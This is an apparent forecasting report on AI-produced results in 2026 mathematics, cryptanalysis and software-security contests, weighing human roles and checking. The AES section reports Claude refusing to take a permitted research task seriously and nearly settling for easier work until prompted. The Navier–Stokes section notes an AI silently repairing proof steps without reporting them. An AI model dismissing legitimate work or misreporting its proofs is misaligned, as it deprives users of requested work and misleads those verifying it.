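Days later, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof (Liu 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). A second success by a different company's model makes it less likely that the first was luck, but how much less depends on what information Mythos had. Once the conjecture was known to be false, anyone setting the problem could have told the model so, even by accident. That was Gowers's first hint, and he thought it was very helpful because most experts believed the conjecture was true.

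### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and uses addition and multiplication to compute a new list of the same length. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be undone near any given point. The Jacobian conjecture held that a single polynomial map would then undo it everywhere.

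On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample on X that he had found with Claude Fable 5. It is a degree-7 map in three complex variables that sends different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. It disproves the conjecture in every dimension from three upwards. According to Liu, experts mostly care about dimension two, which remains wide open.

Such a counterexample is unusually easy to check, because anyone with computer algebra software can multiply out the determinant and evaluate the map at two points. A formal verification in Isabelle, a proof checker comparable to Lean, followed within a day, and Terence Tao wrote an explanation.

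The human contribution is less clear. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem. Alpöge thanked him in the post, along with "other close friend fable", which had been busy during the football World Cup final. The model seems to have worked for some time while Alpöge watched the match. But a joke in a social media post doesn't establish what he had asked the model to do, or how many other approaches the two had already tried.

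Hilton's argument explains this case best of the six. A program can test a candidate map in moments, so an AI can propose many bad ones without losing much time.

### Two-thirds of the zeros

The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. Apart from some trivial ones, each point where the function equals zero adds finer detail about how the primes are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these nontrivial zeros lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. Over decades, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

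Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each take on part of a job. They ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts, compared their conjectures with known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", which Anthropic thinks helped because the model at first doubted that it could make progress. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes). Anthropic does not give the cost in dollars.

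One of the published transcripts records an example of this delegation. According to Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, a subagent labelled E2 worked for three and a half hours on the night of 3 August, on instructions from the coordinating Claude rather than a person. It found that the idea it had been told to develop did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a different argument that its instructions had not suggested.

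The final proof combines recent work by several mathematicians with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. It puts all the zeros into a single quadratic form, in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off it contribute negative ones. It then applies an inequality that relates the rank of the form to two averages. Other subagents searched for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch, and downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found it. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the proof, as did two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston. Goldston had co-written some of the work it builds on. Claude also produced a Lean version with help from another Anthropic employee, and that version passes comparator.

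James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American (*No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*) that the problem had needed a real new idea and that the result seemed to provide one. Even optimistically, he saw no route from there to the Riemann hypothesis. Proving that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would still not have been enough, because there are infinitely many zeros and a few exceptions would make up 0% of them.

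Of the six cases, this one has the best-documented evidence of autonomy. Nobody supplied a mathematical hint, and the person in charge could not have supplied one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT saw it as evidence that AI can do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it", since Claude had failed at the task it was given and found a worthwhile related one. This bears only slightly on the argument about problem choice, because the percentage of zeros on the line was an established numerical target and Claude did not have to work out that raising it would interest people.

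### Navier–Stokes, with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of a fluid with friction, such as water. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that such a flow can blow up in three dimensions if a suitable smooth external force acts on the fluid. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean code. According to Liu, a large swarm of agents produced the proof.

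Opinions differ on whether this solved a Millennium problem. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, describe it as OpenAI's solution to one. Charles Fefferman's official description of the prize problem allows a smooth force in the versions that ask for a breakdown. But Liu says it isn't the *unforced* Millennium problem, and the forced version is less interesting and ought to be much easier. Both descriptions are defensible, but readers who know only the headline will probably think of the harder, unforced version.

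The dispute over credit began at once. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about his progress with Alpöge on closely related problems and about his dealings with OpenAI. Building on a programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, the two had proved blowup with a smooth force for several fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a frictionless fluid. The method adds small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow, one after another, and uses the slower parts of the flow to amplify each correction until it dominates the flow. Tao (2026) called the work a remarkable achievement. He noted that it contained significant AI input, that Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form, and that outside events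 had forced them to publish far earlier than planned.

Two groups announced closely related results within a day of each other, both with heavy use of AI, on a subject where two other people had supplied a promising approach. De Toffoli and Duede describe a debate about credit and about how much the humans and the machines had each contributed. The second issue matters more for anyone using the result as an indicator, and the Lean certificate doesn't settle it. A model that found its own way to a solution from the bare problem would be much stronger evidence than one that people or papers had pointed towards the right approach.

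There is also a dispute about the Lean proof itself. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in October that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof that OpenAI published. Liu, apparently referring to the same paper, says the dispute is about whether the formal statement of the theorem captures the informal one. If only the proofs differ, the theorem still holds but OpenAI's written proof is unverified, whereas if the statements differ, Lean has verified a different theorem. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean can easily cause the first problem, because it can repair a faulty step without reporting it, or replace the step with another argument that Lean's kernel accepts.

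On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of blowup for Navier–Stokes *without* a force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) explains the strategy, which experts had regarded as one of the likely routes. A computer first constructs an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists nearby. Tao says that the paper is technically readable by a person and its general strategy is clear, but that the authors still have work to do before it counts as a professionally written proof. A companion result for the Euler equations, by Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu, is already in readable form.

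The unforced proof has a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. When Liu wrote in late November, nobody outside the project had checked it, and the authors had not released the numerical part, in which a computer constructs the approximate solution that the rigorous argument starts from. By then, many of the people who might have checked the proof were busy with something else that Alpöge had released the same day.

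### The Riemann hypothesis

In August, Anthropic said it did not expect the methods behind Claude's 67.2% to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. About three months later, Alpöge posted a four-page note saying he believed he had proved it by another method, with 17 million lines of Lean to support the proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if the hypothesis is true, mathematicians have the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Alpöge's method also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of similar functions.

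According to Torres, Sutherland was the first to compile the code and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University was the second. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that within a day dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers then wrote a separate file containing only the statement of the hypothesis, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The statement came from Mathlib, where experts in number theory had already vetted it, so its definitions could not have been tailored to the proof.

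Lean's own kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the export. The export is inert data, so malicious code hidden in the source files could not have interfered with the checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under supervision. For readers who distrust Claude's software checking Claude's proof, con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and third-party checkers agreed with it.

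### Alpöge's part and Claude's

In the note, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge writes that he had been trying to combine two quite different ideas that occur together in a "toy setting", a simpler problem where they make a celebrated result very easy. He then guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

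He gives one example out of what he says were tens. The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov about function fields, a setting where mathematicians proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis long ago. Stepanov's method constructs a function that vanishes many times at every solution to an equation. A function of limited degree can vanish only so many times, which limits the number of solutions. Vanishing many times at a point is a condition on the function's derivatives, so the method breaks down for ordinary numbers, because nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

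The ideas from the toy setting suggested a substitute, a chain of theta lifts in which each lift imitates one repetition. Theta lifts are operations that carry certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts. Alpöge thinks this will make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but he also asks what else the length could have been. The suggestion makes some sense in hindsight, because under the Riemann hypothesis the error in such a count is roughly √*X*.

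By Alpöge's own account, he chose the problem and the general approach, and Claude made some of the decisive choices within that approach and did an enormous amount of detailed work. He works for the company that sells Claude, but mathematicians don't usually give away credit for the most famous theorem in their field, and he could easily have claimed more.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have produced the solution alone, because it required months of extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. Alpöge's timeline is shorter, running from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result about a "Stepanov determinant", to 16 November. But he also mentions months of wider work with Claude,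 so he and Marcus may be counting from different starting points. The proof also drew on work by others, since the timeline begins with a competitor's result.

Marcus is right that the guidance was extensive, but that doesn't show it was necessary. The closest test was Sumner's experiment in August, when Claude tried the same problem without a mathematician guiding it and failed. This supports Marcus only somewhat, because OpenAI's October result did not exist yet and Anthropic may well have improved the model by November. A proper test would give the November model the October result and ask it, many times, to prove the hypothesis with no other guidance. Anthropic could run this test, but it would have to prevent the model from accessing the proof, which is now public.

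The difference matters for AI research. If models need someone like Alpöge to find the right setting, they will make an AI company's best researchers far more productive, but the company will still depend on them. If a bare prompt would soon have been enough, the company will soon stop depending on those researchers.

### A proof that nobody has read

There is no paper, and the Lean code was the only part of the announcement that anyone had checked. Alpöge said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later admitted on X to padding the figure as a joke because he finds big numbers funny. The real length is about 60,000 pages, and he bets that most of it is unnecessary. Several commentators, including Marcus, had already repeated the larger number.

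Tao ranked the three results of 20 November by how well people had digested them, and put this one last. On a very early look, the proof seems to use the full power of the Langlands programme, a large body of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to other fields, together with modern arithmetic geometry. Tao expects the proof to take some time to digest, but points out that this one, at least, has a human author whom people can ask about it. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

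Nobody can apply Gowers's measure to the proof until people understand it. An expert might be able to reconstruct it from a page of hints, with the other 59,999 pages being routine work of the kind machines do well. Or it might contain a long series of surprising ideas, which would be much better evidence that AI can have the kind of insight that AI research sometimes needs. That would also undermine any reassurance people took from the unit-distance disproof being a counterexample. Alpöge's remark about √*X* suggests that the proof contains at least some surprising ideas, and his remark that most of the text is unnecessary suggests that it also contains a lot of routine work.

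People write short proofs partly because long ones are tiring to write and check, but that reason doesn't apply to a model whose work goes straight to Lean. Writing at such length would work badly in a field without something like Lean's kernel to check the reasoning automatically. If an AI submitted 60,000 pages of reasoning about why a training method should work, researchers would still have to run the experiment.

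### Masullo's draft

A human attempt at the same theorem became public on the same day, 20 November, when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that Vakil posted it a year earlier than planned and that Brian Conrad, also of Stanford, had been reading it for months. Landymore says that Masullo had worked on the problem for more than a decade and that Anthropic's announcement forced the early release.

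About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in it with the help of various AI models. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo himself said the manuscript was far from ready. The problems may be repairable, and a draft that its author did not want to publish yet deserves some patience.

Because Masullo's human-written proof was readable, strangers using AI models could report problems in it within an evening. A Lean check took a day to establish that the AI's unreadable proof was correct. Referees often take a year or more over a paper much shorter than either. The speed of the reports on Masullo's draft may be more relevant to AI research than the speed of the Lean check, because AI research has plenty of written arguments and almost no formal proofs. An AI that reliably finds errors in prose would be useful there immediately. However,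 eight hours of unconfirmed reports about one manuscript are weak evidence that such an AI exists, and nobody has counted the false alarms.

### The six cases side by side

The table sets out the human role and the check in each case. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Date (2026) | Problem | Check | Human role | Cost or scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distances: conjecture false | Outside mathematicians read the proof and rewrote it | OpenAI supplied a set of problems; people edited the text | – |
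| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture: false in three or more dimensions | Isabelle, within a day | Mathew suggested the problem; Alpöge ran the model | – |
| August | Zeta zeros on the line: from 41.6% to 67.2% | Two company and two outside experts; Lean | A non-mathematician gave the task and encouragement | 31 million output tokens |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes blowup with a force | Lean, about 230,000 lines; critics dispute the match with the written version | In dispute | A large swarm of agents |
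| 20 November | Navier–Stokes blowup without a force | Lean, about 600,000 lines; no outside check by late November | Buckmaster and Alpöge directed the work | – |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis: true | Lean, 17 million lines; several independent checkers | Alpöge chose the approach and steered | About six weeks |

Like medical case reports, these results show that something can happen at least once. In 2026, a model could settle a well-known open problem without a mathematical hint, and a non-mathematician could get a real advance in number theory from a model by telling it to keep going.

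We can't tell from one example how often AI produces such results. Wood complains in her remarks for Alon and colleagues that the unit-distance result does not show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Litt observes there that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. The August experiment was reported more openly than most, since Anthropic discloses 650 failed ideas and admits that Claude failed at its actual task. But we don't know how many other employees gave Claude a famous problem that summer and got nothing worth announcing.

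The cases are also not independent of one another. Alpöge found the Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann proof with Claude, co-wrote the unforced Navier–Stokes proof, and helped to check the result on zeta zeros. Liu lists two more results that Alpöge produced with Claude in August, one on Hadamard matrices, with two co-authors, and one on the six-dimensional sphere. Alpöge may be unusually good at steering a model, in which case the results depend on a rare human skill. Or he may mainly have early access to strong models and a lot of computing power, in which case many number theorists would do as well in his position. We could tell which explanation is right by seeing what other mathematicians achieve once they have comparable models. Until then, his results should be treated as closer to one case than to several.

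The costs are mostly unknown, and the one good figure, 31 million tokens, covers only the two successful sessions. It leaves out the staff who checked the result, the development of the model, and anything Anthropic spent on failed attempts. This is a serious gap for forecasting automated research, because a company will hand over its research when AI does it better or more cheaply than its staff. A theorem that cost a fortune in computing power would be weak evidence of when that will happen.

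More announcements like these will not fill these gaps by themselves. OpenAI released ten further results in August and 722 manuscripts in October, but calculating even a rough success rate requires knowing how many problems were attempted. Liu puts that number at about 4,000 for the October release. Exercises such as First Proof, in which mathematicians choose the problems before any model has tried them, come closer to measuring a success rate.

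## Published results in cryptanalysis

Most major targets in cryptanalysis have a best published attack, with an estimate of how many steps it takes. If an AI system finds a faster attack, anyone can see how much faster it is, whereas mathematicians may disagree for years about how deep a proof is. The published attack also gives some idea of the competition, because other experts have usually been trying to beat it.

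### HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two results that the company's researchers obtained with the model Claude Mythos Preview and published on 28 July. The more important one weakens HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message or released a piece of software. A large enough quantum computer would break most signature schemes now in use, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for new ones. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. It was one of the nine remaining candidates, according to the forum post *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost* (2026).

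The attack cuts HAWK's effective key size in half. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. The designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but that would have reduced the efficiency that was much of HAWK's appeal.

This result was easy to check because the attack can be run. Mythos Preview broke two HAWK-256 challenge keys in a few hours on one server, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June, and they helped to verify the attack. On 29 July, a day after the announcement, they confirmed the loss of strength and withdrew HAWK from NIST's process, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. Earlier that day, the site had found no independent reproduction, but the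 designers had at least as much reason as anyone to look for a mistake before withdrawing their own candidate.

Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, the mathematical objects behind HAWK, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how Claude should keep track of its ideas. Several copies of Claude worked together. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, and the attack exists only because another pursued it. A single run could easily have ended with a report that HAWK was sound.

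### Seven rounds of AES

The other July result concerns the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001 and which protects a large part of the world's data. AES scrambles a message in repeated rounds of the same operation, 10 in the version at issue. Cryptanalysts study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on a 7-round version 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures running time. The previous record had stood since 2013.

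This attack is impractical because it still takes about 2⁸⁹ operations and requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. It does not reduce the security of the full cipher.

Anthropic published the prompts its researcher used. At first Claude refused to take the task seriously, arguing that AES was the most-studied block cipher and there was nothing easy to find. The researcher told it that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and Claude then rewrote its own instructions to search for new ideas. After the researcher suggested the 7-round version, the main idea took three more days and three substantive prompts. One of these told Claude not to switch to a different cipher, and another asked for "proper research" instead of easy results. The project used about a billion output tokens and again cost roughly $100,000.

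The prompts contain no cryptography, so the technical ideas were Claude's. But the researcher picked the target and twice stopped Claude from settling for something easier. Otherwise, it would apparently have given up or switched to another problem. Jarred Sumner had a similar experience a month later with the zeros of the zeta function, when the model also had to be told that the problem was worth attempting. This is a strange weakness, but developers can probably fix it easily, perhaps mostly with a short standing instruction to be ambitious.

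The need for human checking will be harder to remove. Claude took about a week to find the AES attack. Two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Learning the subject, checking the claim and writing the paper took several hundred hours, by the company's count. The researchers were not cryptographers, and specialists would have been faster. Still, if Claude had found the attack in an hour instead of a week, the project would have taken about four weeks instead of five. Anthropic expects human researchers to become the bottleneck more often as models produce more results than people can validate.

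### How good were the July results?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thought the HAWK attack was a meaningful practical advance because it came with working code and eliminated a scheme that had a real chance of becoming a standard. He considered the AES result much less interesting. It improves an old attack by a modest constant factor, and because nobody can run the attack, it is unclear how much of the speed-up would remain once all the computing requirements were counted.

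In Green's view, even the HAWK attack involved no fundamentally new mathematics and came from applying well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate*, another team attacked HAWK at about the same time by a different mathematical route, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The success of both routes suggests that HAWK was weaker than its reputation implied, and that too few people had been willing to spend weeks attacking it.

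Anthropic's follow-up experiments fit this explanation. LEA is a cipher for small, low-power devices. The best published attack on a version with 13 of its 24 rounds needed about 2⁸⁶ steps, and Mythos Preview found one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. It also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the Serpent cipher. It improved attacks on the widely studied Salsa20 and SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten. These results were preliminary when Anthropic described them, and gains can be compared across designs only roughly. But the gains seem to be largest where fewer experts had looked, as one would expect if AI mostly supplies patient, competent labour to a field that is short of it.

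The AES result is less impressive than the HAWK result but may be more informative for predicting automated AI research. Claude could test the HAWK attack by running it, so Hilton's argument about easy checking applies fairly well to that success. It could test only parts of the AES attack and had to get the rest right by reasoning, which is closer to the position of a researcher who can't afford a full-scale training run. However, one modest success in a week of trying is weak evidence, and people still had to check what no program could.

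### The lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, all based on results that an internal research version of Claude found. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and certain problems about lattices seem hard even for quantum computers. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, both use *structured* lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes the schemes faster and more compact. Cryptographers had long worried that the structure might also help an attacker.

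One of the papers shows that it does, in theory. It gives a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. According to Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the number of steps for a fixed number of components is about

*n* to the power *O*(log *n*),

where *n* measures the size of each component of the lattice. This grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ.

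### An asymptotic gain and a practical break

An asymptotic result describes what happens as *n* becomes very large, so it may not affect any system in use. As a made-up example, suppose the old attack takes 2 to the power *n*/2 steps and a new, quasi-polynomial attack takes 2 to the power 20(log₂ *n*)². At *n* = 1,024, the old attack takes 2 to the power 512 steps and the new one takes 2 to the power 2,000, so the new attack is slower.

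| Size *n* | Old attack (invented) | New attack (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ steps | 2¹²⁸⁰ steps |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2³³⁸⁰ steps |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ steps | 2⁵¹²⁰ steps |

The new attack far outperforms the old one when *n* is large enough, but at *n* = 256 it is vastly worse, and even the old attack is impractical at that size. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use *n* = 256. They reach higher security levels by adding components instead of increasing *n*, so their stronger versions are no closer to the sizes at which the new attack has an advantage.

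The review group, a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, calls the amount of computation the attack requires "galactic". Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, it estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against the smallest versions of the standards (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). The group used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate these requirements, so its review depends partly on the same kind of system whose work it is assessing.

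In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) called the result "a huge development in cryptanalysis" but no imminent danger, and warned that constants "can be and very often are improved". He wrote this hours before the papers came out and assumed that the claim was correct. Three independent researchers later confirmed in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that Anthropic had found a way to attack the method, and one of them said it came as a surprise "as a theoretical matter". The review group also expects improvements soon, but cannot say whether they will ever make the systems people use easier to break.

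On 3 December NIST (2026) stated that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and it told organisations to adopt the standards faster. NIST's confidence is compatible with Aaronson's alarm because he was mainly concerned with whether the underlying problems are hard as *n* grows, while NIST was mainly concerned with whether anyone can break the standards at their present size. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, expected experts to need weeks or months to work out what the attack means for the standards.

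The checking went better than it had for AES. Anthropic gave drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and supplied Lean proofs. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) cautions that the formal proofs don't establish every claim in the papers, which is again the problem of statement fidelity. Even so, Claude's attack had survived two weeks of expert reading before publication, longer than Yilei Chen's attack lasted in 2024.

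### Three papers that make some systems look safer

The other three papers received much less attention. They strengthen the theoretical case for lattice cryptography, especially for schemes that use *unstructured* lattices, which are slower but give an attacker less to exploit. Anthropic also told the review group that it had found no better quantum attack on those schemes and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme. The group regards all this as "meaningful evidence" that the main unstructured systems are secure.

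Failed attacks are also useful for judging what AI can do, but companies seldom report them. An attack that fails after a week of serious effort is evidence about both the scheme and the model, whereas little can be learned about either from an afternoon's attempt. The Cryptography Incident Review Group therefore asks AI companies to report all their attempts, including the systems that held out and the amount of work that went into attacking each one. These reports would make it possible to calculate how often attacks succeed. Cryptographers may have more success in obtaining them than forecasters would, because a list of schemes that withstood a strong model helps everyone who has to choose one.

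### One problem, two proofs

Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes how AI helped prove the security of a scheme for unclonable encryption, a topic in theoretical cryptography. Unclonable encryption uses the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. It aims to encrypt a message so that a thief cannot split it into two copies that both become readable once the key is known. Earlier schemes were either inefficient or relied on unproven assumptions, and researchers wanted one that avoided both problems.

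Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Amit Sahai of the University of California, Los Angeles, both heard the question posed at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Each gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a version of OpenAI's model that runs four agents in parallel by default. Ragavan let it work for two hours at a time, then checked its progress and redirected it when necessary. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, used a system built at Sahai's university that makes models propose and criticise solutions. Both efforts produced a proof. The two papers went to the same preprint server on the same day, three hours and 18 minutes apart. Ragavan said it had been "two weeks and a day since this idea even formed".

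The coincidence is informative because the two teams steered the model in different ways. With Alpöge's results, it is hard to separate the model's contribution from that of an exceptionally skilled user. Here the model seems to have mattered more than the user, since Ragavan had tried and failed to solve the same problem a couple of years earlier. We don't know how many other people in the audience tried the same thing and failed.

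The result was less novel than it first appeared. Just before posting the paper, Ananth remembered that he had seen the scheme somewhere. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa, who helped create the modern framework for unclonable encryption, had published essentially the same construction with several collaborators earlier in the year. The new papers added a proof that the construction offers the stronger security people had been looking for. Broadbent finds the results convincing, but says that "in hindsight, this was an obvious thing to look into", and that the field had more or less supplied the answer already.

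Broadbent's remark is more specific than the common observation that good ideas look obvious afterwards, though this one had not been obvious enough for Ragavan to find unaided. The scheme was already in print, and on Gowers's measure, a single hint to prove it secure would have taken an expert a good part of the way. Together with Green's view of HAWK, this suggests that AI in mid-2026 was very good at finishing work that was nearly complete in the literature. How far that skill would speed up AI research depends on how much of the field consists of such work. If Greenblatt is right that a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, there may be plenty of it.

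Ananth recognised the overlap from memory at the last moment. A busier author, or one from a neighbouring field, might well have missed it and announced that the model had invented the scheme.

### How much the record is worth

Cryptanalysis is useful as an indicator mainly because new attacks can be compared with long-standing records. Experts had studied AES closely, and a claim to have beaten a 2013 attack by a factor of 200 is precise enough to be proved wrong. Results on younger designs call for more caution. HAWK had been under review for two years, but few people can attack a lattice scheme, and they had several other candidates to study at the same time. People also break candidates late in the process without AI, as they did with SIKE. Anthropic does not say how many of HAWK's eight surviving rivals Mythos Preview had tried to attack, so we can't work out a success rate even for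 this one competition.

The shortage of experts also weakens the checks on these results. HAWK's designers verified the attack on HAWK, Anthropic's own staff did most of the validation for AES, and the lattice papers needed a newly formed panel. Those three results came in five months, and if models start to produce dozens a month, most will go unchecked unless other models check them. Attacks that can be run are easier to confirm, so they may come to dominate the public record.

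### What the public record leaves out

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers appeared, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not say what the discoveries were, and at first it was unclear whether they meant only Anthropic's papers.

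A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the new encryption threat concerned other algorithms, ones in use today, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. Martin (2026) quotes him in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* as saying that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid". The centre had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, and Whitehouse would not say who had made the discovery.

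In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "while testing unreleased models". They had reported the weaknesses to the government, and these were the weaknesses it referred to on 2 December. A source now connects the discoveries with AI, but it doesn't show how much of the work the models did. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

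Outsiders can't check any of this the way anyone can check the HAWK code. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST's statement of confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work, and that the experts who know more are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. Still, the discoveries seem very likely to be real, based on indirect evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are bringing forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which would be an expensive step to take just for publicity, and the British agency has no model to sell. But outsiders don't know the algorithms, the size of the gains or the human role, so they can't say whether the discoveries resemble the HAWK result or something much deeper.

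The gap between what AI has done and what the public knows may soon grow. A Reuters report of 6 December, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency. One source says Anthropic has been on hold since October. If so, the lattice results were probably at least a month old when they appeared. The NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do such work, and a right to see significant findings first.

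Under this kind of secrecy, the public record will understate the best results more than the ordinary ones, and the error will grow as the models improve. A faster attack on seven rounds of AES is safe to publish because it threatens nobody, but a government will want to keep quiet about a practical attack on a cipher in daily use. Foreign companies may still publish, as Soghoian told Reuters, but their models may be some months behind. If no American company announces an important attack in 2027, outsiders will be able to infer almost nothing about whether American models could have found one.

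## Security contests, bug bounties and flaws found in real software

Flaws in ordinary software also start out secret, but usually only until the developers release a fix. Many developers then publicly describe the flaw and credit whoever reported it. Security can therefore offer forecasters thousands of claims by AI systems that other people, often with good reason to say no, have accepted or rejected. Mathematics and cryptanalysis mostly lack such a record.

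### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best-documented contest is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the August 2025 final, where their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. The study *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the organisers' records and the finalists' code, reports that each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

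The organisers planted 63 flaws. They wrote most of these for the contest, modelling them on old ones, so that they could not have appeared in any language model's training data. A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw and more points for a repair that left the program working. Late or inaccurate submissions earned less.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The figures in the semifinal a year earlier were 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, the contest's only novel results. The software's maintainers found and fixed one of the 18 at about the same time.

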